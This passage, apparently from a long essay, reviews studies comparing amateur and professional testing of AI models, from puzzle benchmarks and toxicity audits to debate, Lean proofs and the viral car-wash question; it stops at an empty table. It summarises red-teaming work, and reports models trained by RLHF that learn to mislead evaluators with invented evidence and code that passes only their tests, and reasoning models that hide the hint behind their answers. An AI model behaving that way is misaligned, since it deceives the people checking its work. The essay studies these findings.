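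The reply's third objection was that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. It reported "very high accuracy" without giving figures, and noted that it had run too few trials. The result is plausible because the program is a standard textbook exercise. But Apple was testing whether models could carry out the procedure, which a model may be unable to do even if it can write the procedure down. The models Apple tested failed at about the same puzzle size even when they were given the procedure.

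Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply as a joke, and The Decoder reports that he was surprised by how many people took it seriously. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him explaining that a researcher had told him conferences regularly receive submissions of about that quality. The reply's reference list should have made readers suspicious, because it gives the Apple paper the catalogue number of the paper that introduced DeepSeek-R1. But the Apple paper's unsolvable puzzles were a real flaw, and readers could confirm this without trusting the rest of the reply.

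Later experiments support Apple on the Tower of Hanoi more than on the river crossing. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at each puzzle size. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so the model never had to write a long answer. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, but they don't fit the claim that the model could solve the puzzle and only lacked space to write the answer. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that no model in its Tower of Hanoi experiments ran out of room, and that token limits were not the main constraint.

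On the river crossing, Gemini did much better than the models Apple tested. It had little trouble with two-person boats, which Apple had used for two and three pairs, so the early failures may have been specific to those models. It also moved 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, but this takes almost no planning. Two pairs cross together and one pair returns for the next, so no actor ever leaves his agent, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, where few sequences work. Apple was right that these models have trouble with some solvable puzzles, but wrong to treat size as the measure of difficulty across its river-crossing tests. "Fundamental barriers" was too strong a conclusion from four puzzles and a handful of models from early 2025.

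### What fixed tests miss

Professionals are good at measuring failures they already know about. OpenAI ran each task 64 times to get a good estimate of how often o3 failed, and its engineers could then judge whether the test was to blame. But repeating a test only makes its result more precise; it adds no new questions. OpenAI had no test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic's benchmarks did not reveal that some customers' requests were going to the wrong servers. Users came across both problems because they were using the models for their own purposes.

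The SWE-bench audit has a similar gap. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, which helps to find tests that reject correct code but is likely to miss tests that accept faulty code, because o3 would appear to have solved those tasks. A programmer who installed an accepted repair and saw it break could find such a test in an afternoon.

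## How do amateurs and professionals compare on the same task?

Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison of amateurs and professionals on the same task. In such a study, both groups would test the same model with the same tools for the same number of hours, and judges who did not know who had written each report would count the real faults and the false alarms. The closest studies compare non-experts with the record of earlier professional work, with a standard sampling method or with a company's informal testing of its own models.

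A proper contest would also help to estimate how many faults both groups had missed. If professionals find a faults, amateurs find b, and c faults appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

N ≈ ab/c.

Suppose the professionals find 20 faults and the amateurs 15, with 10 in common. Together they have found 25 different faults out of an estimated 30, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the faults one group finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice both groups will tend to find the obvious faults, so the true total is probably higher.

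### Lay auditors and a toxicity classifier

The closest thing to a direct comparison involves Perspective API, a program that scores comments for toxicity. Publishers such as The New York Times and El País use it to flag or reject abusive comments. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), technical experts had already audited Perspective, so researchers had professional findings to compare with those of amateurs.

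*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) asked 17 people without technical backgrounds to investigate Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity, using a tool the researchers had built called IndieLabel. Each participant rated about 20 comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool then took about 30 seconds to train a small model to predict how that person would rate thousands more. The participant chose a topic, looked at comments where the predicted ratings differed from Perspective's scores, and wrote a report for the developers. Auditing several topics took about half an hour.

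The participants found the same sorts of problems as the experts had. According to Lam, Pan and colleagues, in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, earlier research had shown that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to text that mentioned race or gender identity, or that used phrases associated with African American English. The participants also reported that Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and wrongly flagged slurs reclaimed by the groups they once insulted. Stanford HAI says that some of these problems had never been flagged before, but the paper calls them only "previously underreported".

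This is good evidence that lay people can find many of the same problems as experts when they have suitable tools. But IndieLabel did much of the technical work by picking out the comments most likely to reveal a disagreement. Experts might also have found the veiled hate if they had used it for the same half hour, but none did.

Toxicity is also partly a matter of opinion. The participants disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected to it only as an insult, while others thought it should never be used in their community. Members of the group a slur targets have relevant knowledge that an engineer may lack. That knowledge helps much less in judging whether a chatbot has solved a logic puzzle.

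### Paying people to beat a classifier

An older experiment tested whether lay people could find errors that routine checks miss. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1 per cent of web pages. If a program classifies 95 per cent of both hateful and harmless pages correctly, a reviewer has to check about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it has let through:

1 / (0.001 × 0.05) = 20,000.

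Companies commonly sort pages by the program's confidence score and check an equal number from each band. They find more errors this way, but mostly in borderline cases.

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) instead paid workers on Mechanical Turk to search the web for pages that the program would misclassify. In their first attempts, workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. Many sent in harmless pages that the program had wrongly flagged, because those were easier to find, and some cheated by submitting random pages. In the final version, workers immediately saw how the program had classified each page, and they looked for one kind of error at a time. They earned up to 50 cents per page, with the highest payments for errors the program had made with complete confidence.

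For hate speech, 27 per cent of the workers' pages exposed an error, compared with 9 per cent of the pages in the standard sample. For adult content, the figures were just over 25 per cent and 16 per cent. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were on pages that the program had passed with complete confidence. The two methods also found different kinds of error. A model trained on the errors from one method did poorly on the errors from the other.

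The comparison overstates the workers' success rate. They saw the verdict before submitting a page and could discard pages that had not fooled the program, so the 27 per cent is a share of the pages they submitted, not of all the pages they tried. The experiment also compared two methods rather than two groups of people. Student interns checked the standard sample, and no AI specialists took part in the search. A specialist searching the web for the same reward might have done better than the workers.

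### Quiz writers against quiz programs

*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) recruited people with more relevant skills. Its 115 question writers belonged to the Quizbowl community, which runs quizzes for school and university teams. A Quizbowl question begins with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

The writers tried to produce questions that people could answer and a computer could not. As they typed, the screen showed the program's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had influenced the program most. If a clue led the program to the right answer, the writer could reword it. They wrote 1,213 questions this way. One asked for the number that is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae. The answer is 450, but the program answered "Battle of Thermopylae".

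The researchers then checked whether the questions were too hard. They mixed 60 of them with 60 from a national high school championship and read them all to experienced players. The players got 90 per cent of the new questions right and 84 per cent of the championship ones, a difference that chance could explain, and they answered the new ones earlier. But one program's accuracy fell from 54 to 32 per cent on the new questions, even though the writers had never tested their questions on it. A leading quiz program that had beaten a team of experts by 475 to 200 on ordinary questions lost to a comparable human team by 300 to 30 on the new ones.

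Not every weakness carried over to other programs. Questions written to defeat a program that searched for matching text also made neural networks fail, but those written to defeat a neural network had little effect on the search program. An amateur who finds a failure in one chatbot should test it on others before describing it as a general weakness of AI.

The questions were also difficult for several reasons, some of which had little to do with reasoning. In a sample of 100, a quarter required several steps of reasoning, 38 per cent reworded familiar clues, and 26 per cent contained clues that were new to the programs. Failing to recognise a new clue shows a gap in knowledge, though a question could belong to more than one of these groups.

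The writers were amateurs at AI but experts at writing fair, difficult quiz questions. The study shows that a skill from outside AI can be very useful for writing tests. It had no comparison group of AI researchers, so it does not show which group would have written better ones.

### Crowdworkers and Anthropic's staff

In red teaming, people try to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to get its models to say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35 per cent of them as successes.

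These totals are a poor guide to the typical worker. About 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were particularly effective, but others reused a template and changed a word or two each time. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, so workers could earn more by being quick than by being inventive.

People also found it hard to agree on what counted as success. Anthropic had three reviewers judge a sample of 1,000 conversations. On the five-point scale, agreement among the reviewers and the worker who had made the attempt was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. A puzzle with one right answer avoids much of this problem.

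Anthropic's staff, who knew the models, tested them too and found a class of successful attack that did not appear in the crowdworkers' almost 39,000 attempts. The crowdworkers also never tried to misuse the models' programming ability, which their instructions had not mentioned. Some asked about weapons or chemistry, but the researchers did not know whether these workers could tell if the answers were dangerous.

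However, the crowdworkers found some things before the staff did. Some of their attacks surprised Ganguli and colleagues, including a small group that sought misinformation in subtle ways. The staff's testing was informal, so there is no success rate to compare with the crowdworkers'. The staff also knew how Anthropic had trained the models, which may have helped them more than any general skill at testing.

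### DEF CON and the ARIA pilot

Public events have attracted more people but have not provided a better comparison. In August 2023, leading AI companies supplied models for visitors to attack at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it for the White House as the first public event of its kind. The organisers reported that 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Not all were experienced hackers, and 220 students from 18 states took part, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

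ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that contestants found it hard to make the chatbots break their rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. Judges accepted 76 per cent of submissions that claimed a mathematical error, 61 per cent of those about geography and 45 per cent of those about law.

These percentages are shares of the contestants' submissions, so they don't measure how often the chatbots made errors. Contestants made only 2,702 submissions from 17,469 conversations, fewer than one for every six. Judges agreed with 76 per cent of the claims to have found a mathematical error, which suggests that about a quarter of such claims failed when checked. No group of professional evaluators attempted the same challenges, so nobody can say whether a quarter is a high proportion.

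The organisers set a harder task in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) says that year's event focused on reporting flaws in a single model instead of finding one-off prompts that worked on several. Participants used Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK's AI Safety Institute. They had to find flaws that the model's published documentation did not cover, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, an account by the winner of the prize for best single submission. This task is closer to professional work because a single bad answer does not count as a flaw.

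The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried using both ordinary users and specialists to evaluate AI. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot of its ARIA programme, in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The applications had to handle tasks such as planning meals and discussing television programmes without giving away the plot. NIST examined them through model testing, red teaming and field testing. NIST says field testing should help reveal what people see when they use a system normally, and whom the system helps or harms.

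Professional assessors annotated the results of all three kinds of testing, while the people who had used the applications filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) then combined the assessors' judgements with the users' impressions. The pilot divided the work between the two groups and did not compare how well they did it. Because users and assessors judged the same conversations, researchers could still compare them by counting how often a user was satisfied with an answer that an assessor marked as wrong.

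### Students test four chatbots

The study closest to ordinary amateur testing of reasoning is *Can Consumer Chatbots Reason?* (Shehu, Ababu and colleagues, 2025). It reports on a George Mason University course for 40 undergraduates that required no background in science. In autumn 2025, each team of students wrote ten reasoning questions and put them to the free versions of four chatbots. The teams marked each answer right or wrong, then separately judged whether the chatbot's explanation was logical, followed the rules of the question and supported the answer. Eight teams reported scores that could be compared, covering 80 questions and 320 answers.

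| Chatbot | Correct answers | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.2% | 81.2% |
| Claude | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| Grok 4 | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Perplexity | 73.1% | 66.2% |

The order of the top three chatbots means very little. GPT-5 got 69 of the 80 questions right, Claude 67 and Grok 66, and each had only one try at each question. The teams' own scores for GPT-5 ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, partly because some teams wrote harder questions or marked more strictly. Shehu and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking. Their paper also contains a second, slightly different set of averages, based on nine or ten teams.

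Scoring the explanations separately was the best part of the design. Average scores for answers and explanations differed by only about five points, but there were many mismatches in both directions, which partly cancelled out. One team gave GPT-5 full marks for its answers and 60 per cent for its explanations, so four of its ten correct answers came with faulty reasoning. Another team gave it 80 per cent for answers and 90 per cent for explanations, so at least one wrong answer had an explanation that the students considered valid.

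The students reached conclusions similar to those of professionals at the time. They found that chatbots did well on short arithmetic and simple patterns, but were less reliable on tasks that involved visualising movement in space or applying several rules in turn. A few months earlier, Apple's researchers had reported that reasoning models failed on longer puzzles. One student team called the chatbots "good pattern followers, not reliable general thinkers". This description is more cautious than Apple's suggestion that the models face fundamental barriers to reasoning, and it fits the evidence better.

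The agreement is not fully independent, though. The students had already learned how language models work. Their instructor, who was also the paper's lead author, gave them a list of question types, including spatial puzzles and multi-step transformations, and commented on their questions in class. The paper also cites Apple's study. The students may have found failures in these areas partly because the assignment directed them there.

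Apple's results were also more precise. Its researchers ran repeated trials at each puzzle size, so they could show roughly where a model began to fail. The students asked each question only once, so they could not tell whether a wrong answer was due to the question's difficulty or to chance.

Some of their questions were also faulty. One asked what comes next after "Blue, green, 6, !, a, Weep", which has no single correct answer. Others were sound, such as what a seven-sided shape becomes if it loses a side twice. The students covered a wider range of tasks than Apple's four puzzles, including analogies and emoji patterns. With repeated trials and a check for ambiguity, their questions would have made a respectable small study.

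### Automated testers

AI models are now an alternative to both amateurs and professionals, because they can write test questions far faster than people can. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write questions for a chatbot and a second program to detect offensive replies. The first model wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7 per cent, or more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply.

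The researchers then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies more often. One version succeeded over 40 per cent of the time, but it relied largely on one weakness, with 78 per cent of its questions containing the same word. Thousands of failures may therefore represent only a few failure modes.

Perez and colleagues compared these model-written questions with 2,598 that paid human testers had written. Another version of the trained model produced questions that were about as varied as the human ones and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. Neither people nor models were best on both measures across all the methods. About 36 per cent of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent of the models' questions. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automated testing complement each other.

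This comparison was unfair to the human testers. Their questions came from an existing collection, and Ganguli and colleagues note that the people who wrote it were talking to much smaller chatbots. The largest had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the chatbot in the experiment had 280 billion. The model the testers were compared with had also trained on this chatbot's replies, which the testers had never seen. However, the program that judged the replies had learned from the same human collection, so it may have been better at recognising the kinds of offence those people had provoked.

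Automated testing can replace amateurs when the job is to produce many versions of a known kind of failure, and it can also help them. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes an earlier method in which an algorithm summarises a program's confident decisions as simple rules. It presents these rules as challenges to crowdworkers, who contribute their knowledge of the world.

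Newer tools let the tester choose the subject. Anthropic released one, Petri, as open-source software in October 2025. The tester describes in ordinary English a situation to explore. One model then holds many conversations with the system under test, and another scores the transcripts. Someone who suspects that chatbots ignore a stated error in a watch or a scale could use such a tool to test this in far more settings than she could write herself. She would need some programming skill and money to run the models. She would also have to check a sample of the questions and scores by hand, since a model can write an ambiguous question or mark a correct answer wrong.

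No published study seems to compare amateurs with the automated testers of 2026. The results from 2022 are a poor guide because models have since become much better at both writing and passing tests.

Speed also does not help find faults that nobody has thought to look for. Perez and colleagues' program detected offensive language, so it would have missed a polite reply that flattered the user or miscounted the letters in a word. An automated tester could have run thousands of conversations before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, but somebody would first have had to set it up to detect flattery.

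## Can people judge reasoning in subjects they do not know?

Almost anyone can check a chatbot's answer about whether a traveller will catch a train, but far fewer people can tell whether it has recommended the right surgery or written a valid proof. AI systems now do a lot of specialist work like this. An outsider who wants to criticise it may have to notice that an answer is wrong, find the faulty step, and explain what is wrong with it.

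An old schoolroom trick shows how these jobs differ. Start with two equal numbers, a = b, and argue as follows:

a² = ab

a² − b² = ab − b²

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

a + b = b

Since a = b, the last line becomes 2b = b, so 2 = 1. Everybody notices that this is wrong. Finding the bad step, where (a − b) is cancelled, takes some algebra, and explaining why it is wrong requires knowing that a − b is zero and that dividing by zero is not allowed. In an unfamiliar subject, the conclusion is rarely as absurd as 2 = 1, so an outsider may not notice that anything is wrong.

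### Skilled outsiders with a search engine

Rein and colleagues measured how far general ability and a search engine can replace specialist knowledge when they built GPQA (2023), a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in a subject wrote the questions. Others with the same background tried to answer them, as did skilled non-experts with comparable training in a different subject. The non-experts could search the web freely but could not use an AI model, and they averaged over half an hour per question.

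The specialists got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent excluding mistakes they recognised afterwards. The non-experts got 34 per cent. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25 per cent.

These figures probably understate how well non-experts would do on ordinary specialist questions, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that non-experts failed. GPQA also tested whether people could find an answer themselves. Someone checking a chatbot's answer can also read its reasoning, which could help or mislead them.

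### Flaws in data analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. They showed them a language model's answers to eight business questions about a television company's sales. Each answer described in plain English what the model's code had done. The researchers warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list the answers' shortcomings, and promised the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

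The participants found many valid flaws, but none consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. About 72 per cent of the flaws involved technical content, 33 per cent involved marketing, and 41 per cent needed neither kind of expertise. The categories overlap, and the percentages describe the flaws, so they don't show how likely anyone was to catch each kind. The percentages are also slightly doubtful, because two of them don't correspond to a whole number of the 79 flaws the paper reports.

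Participants were better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions. When the model was asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, it tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. But most missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored the season, which marketing people know well. Virk and Liu conclude that participants had trouble applying what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. No data scientists took part, so the study can't show how much better specialists would have done.

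In a second survey, with 18 people, the researchers tried to make the flaws easier to see. When they set out the model's method as separate steps, eight of nine participants noticed the pricing mistake. By my calculation, chance alone would produce a difference that large from the first survey about one time in seven. When they also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed it. The alternatives seemed to help on some other questions, though often not by pointing to the flaw.

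### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Non-experts often judge an explanation by how coherent it sounds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make coherence a less reliable guide to whether an answer is right. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of a wrong answer because it is well argued, the model can learn to argue well for wrong answers.

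The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

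| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, people's general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, a simple imitation of how people test code | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first of these cases, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

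After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and was less likely to contradict itself within an argument. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. One such program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 27 per cent of the full set. A program written before training passed 58 per cent of the full set, yet often failed the evaluators' first test.

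Wen and colleagues checked whether evaluators had become careless and found that they spent as much time on the trained models' answers, or slightly more. People were misled far less often by models trained on actual correctness, which suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the time limits were strict, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an unhurried tester would do with a 2026 chatbot. The programming evaluators knew how to program, which makes the result more worrying for people who don't.

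### Noticing a flaw and identifying it

Most research on checking AI's work measures only whether the judge reached the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets that also record what the error is. Experts marked long solutions to problems in medicine, surgery, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Researchers can then check whether someone who rejects a solution found the real error or rejected it for a bad reason.

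Even experts often could not identify the fault. On a set of medical questions chosen because they were hard for models, a clinician working alone identified the error in 34 per cent of the flawed solutions. The clinician's F1 score for telling sound solutions from flawed ones was 0.55, where 1 is perfect and calling every solution sound would have scored 0.44. The best AI model scored 0.94 and identified 80 per cent of the errors. The comparison is a little unfair to the clinician, because the answer key drew on several clinicians' views. On surgery questions, a majority vote of three clinicians did about as well as the best models.

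Faulty reasoning can be hard to spot when the conclusion is correct. In one set of arguments that correctly said whether a program works but gave faulty reasons, expert programmers identified the fault in only 26 per cent of cases, and the best model in 40 per cent. Recchia and colleagues note that the experts often disagreed with one another, so some of the cases may be ambiguous. All these figures are also somewhat uncertain because a language model determined whether two descriptions referred to the same error.

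The study did not test lay people, but its data are public. Before publishing a critique in a subject, an amateur could mark some of the solutions herself and compare her results with the experts' notes to learn how often she misses errors in that subject.

### Debate between models

If a judge can't find the flaw alone, another AI model might point it out. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single adviser, where one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use is structured much like the single-adviser arrangement, since the user has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

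Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) report the best result for debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. The AI models could read and quote the stories, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with one model advising them and 88 per cent with two models debating.

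These judges lacked the text, though, and would have understood it if they had been given it, so a verified quotation could settle the matter. But someone who does not know organic chemistry may learn nothing from a genuine quotation from a chemistry paper. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and say that without verified quotations a debater could invent a different story.

Debate has helped less when the judge can already see all the evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and science, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. The paper also describes two earlier trials in which short debates between people did not significantly improve human judges'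 accuracy.

Later studies used human judges on matters of fact. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose by 6.9 per cent after a debate and fell by 1.3 per cent after hearing a single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological developments that few know about, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

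The judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a Wilson interval of about 47 to 67 per cent for their final accuracy. The debate improved on their first answers, but the result does not establish that they ended up doing better than chance. Combining several people's answers, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help.

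A full debate may also be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI judges on programming and logic problems and let a critic choose whether to agree with the proposed answer. This helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

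Five pairings of AI models are weak evidence about people, but the method is easy to copy. An outsider can ask a second chatbot to find a mistake in the first one's answer, then check any specific claim it makes. If it says that a program fails when the list is empty, she can run the program with an empty list. She learns very little if the second chatbot only says that the reasoning is weak.

### Teaching people where a model fails

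A user could also learn beforehand which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching. For a group of similar questions,

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group.

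Coverage is the share of a model's errors that a pattern accounts for, and the error ratio compares wrong answers with right ones when the pattern occurs. The researchers set the threshold for the error ratio at 0.5, at which the model is wrong one time in three. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns above the threshold, which covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2 per cent, so someone who learned that pattern would have no warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors.

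An earlier study taught people GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, but they did not answer more questions correctly with its help. Stringham and colleagues repeated the lesson with 20 people and instead measured whether they could tell when the model was likely to be wrong. Eighteen improved. The two findings are compatible because a person may know not to trust the model on a question and still be unable to answer it herself.

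The lesson also made participants worse at predicting failures in some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64 to 12 per cent on questions about moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning. The researchers think participants matched these questions to descriptions that did not really apply. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after a trial with crowdworkers went badly. They saw the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and the researchers describe no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

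### When the written steps are not the real ones

So far I have treated a model's explanation as an argument to check. The explanation may leave out things that influenced the model's answer, yet critics often also treat it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Sometimes a model switched to the hinted answer. The hint was almost certainly the reason in most of these cases, so an honest account should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Otherwise, they gave reasons for the new answer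 as if they had reached it without the hint.

Both models date from early 2025, and current models may have different rates. The hints were also artificial. But the experiment still shows that a model can write a complete and plausible argument that leaves out what determined its answer.

A critic who finds an invalid step can therefore conclude that the argument is bad, but not that the step caused the wrong answer. If the working is flawless, she still can't conclude that the model reached its answer that way. So the George Mason students who marked chatbots' explanations separately from their answers were grading the explanations as arguments, which is still worth doing because users read and rely on them.

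Someone who doesn't know a subject can still test whether a chatbot's stated reason affected its answer, though the test won't show whether the answer is right. Suppose a chatbot recommends one drug over another "because the patient has poor kidney function". The tester asks in several new conversations about a patient who is identical except for having healthy kidneys. If the recommendation never changes, kidney function probably didn't decide it, though the chatbot may have had a second reason that was enough by itself.

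### Machine-checked proofs

Outsiders have unusual help in judging mathematics, because a computer can check some proofs completely. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-produced mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician, or a model, writes a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a small program called the kernel to check every step. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof and shows where the check failed.

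Anyone can install Lean for free and run the check. If the proof passes, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file, regardless of how long the proof is or who or what wrote it. An outsider doesn't have to follow the steps, and a persuasive style can't affect the result. She does have to make sure that the proof is complete, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step. Lean warns about this, and a one-line command lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including any the author added.

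The check doesn't show that the formal theorem means what the manuscript claims. If someone mistakenly writes conditions that no number satisfies, Lean will accept almost any claim about numbers that meet them. For example, the statement "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. Definitions can also mislead. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what a reader expects.

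Someone who knows the subject therefore has to check that the formal statement, including its definitions, matches the claim in ordinary language. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement may take up a few lines and the proof thousands. An outsider can do part of this check by trying small cases. If a theorem is meant to cover all numbers of some kind, she can look for one number that meets its conditions, and ask for an explanation if she can't find any.

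She also can't learn from Lean whether a result is new or important, or whether the rest of the manuscript describes it fairly. If a check fails, the theorem may still be true and the proof merely incomplete. The manuscripts are so recent that few mathematicians outside OpenAI can have had time to study them. An outsider has to wait for specialists to read the ones without a Lean proof, and 722 manuscripts are far more than specialists can referee quickly.

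## How did one user's question about a car wash become a benchmark?

In February 2026 Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all told him to walk, even though the car had to be at the car wash to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates his post about it to 15 February. Anyone can see the mistake without specialist knowledge, and by the end of the year two university teams had built benchmarks around it.

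### From Mastodon to 53 models

The post soon reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). Ryan Allen then published tests on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that anyone could measure how often a model failed. His version put the car wash 100 metres away, while IBM's later *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think it means* put it 100 feet away. Neither Jo nor Li and colleagues say whether Kévin has any training in AI, so it is unclear whether he is an amateur in the sense used here.

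The first large test came four days after the post. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports asking 53 models the original question once each. Eleven gave the correct answer, "drive". When he asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time, and 33 were never right. Perplexity's Sonar had answered correctly the first time, arguing that producing the food to fuel a walk pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats it gave the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

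The polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent correctly chose "drive", fewer than one might expect. The 95 per cent interval is about 71 to 72 per cent. Wunderlich compares this with GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. But with only ten answers, GPT-5's interval is 40 to 89 per cent, and even a model that got all ten right could have a true rate of 72 per cent. The human figure also measures how many people answered correctly, while GPT-5's measures how often one model did. Most people who answered correctly would probably do so again tomorrow, whereas GPT-5 gave both answers to the same question. The people chose between two buttons and had little reason to think hard, so some of their errors may have been careless.

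Wunderlich recommends giving models more context as a remedy. He writes for Opper, a company that sells tools for doing this, along with access to AI models. He has published the data from every run, so readers can check his counts themselves.

### Heejin Jo's experiment

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, came to the question through InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during job interviews. InterviewMate answered "drive", while the standalone chatbots Jo tried answered "walk". To find out which part of InterviewMate's hidden instructions caused the different answer, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 Allen's 100-metre version of the question under six sets of instructions, in 20 fresh conversations each. The intervals below are Wilson intervals.

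| Instructions given to the model | Said "drive" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
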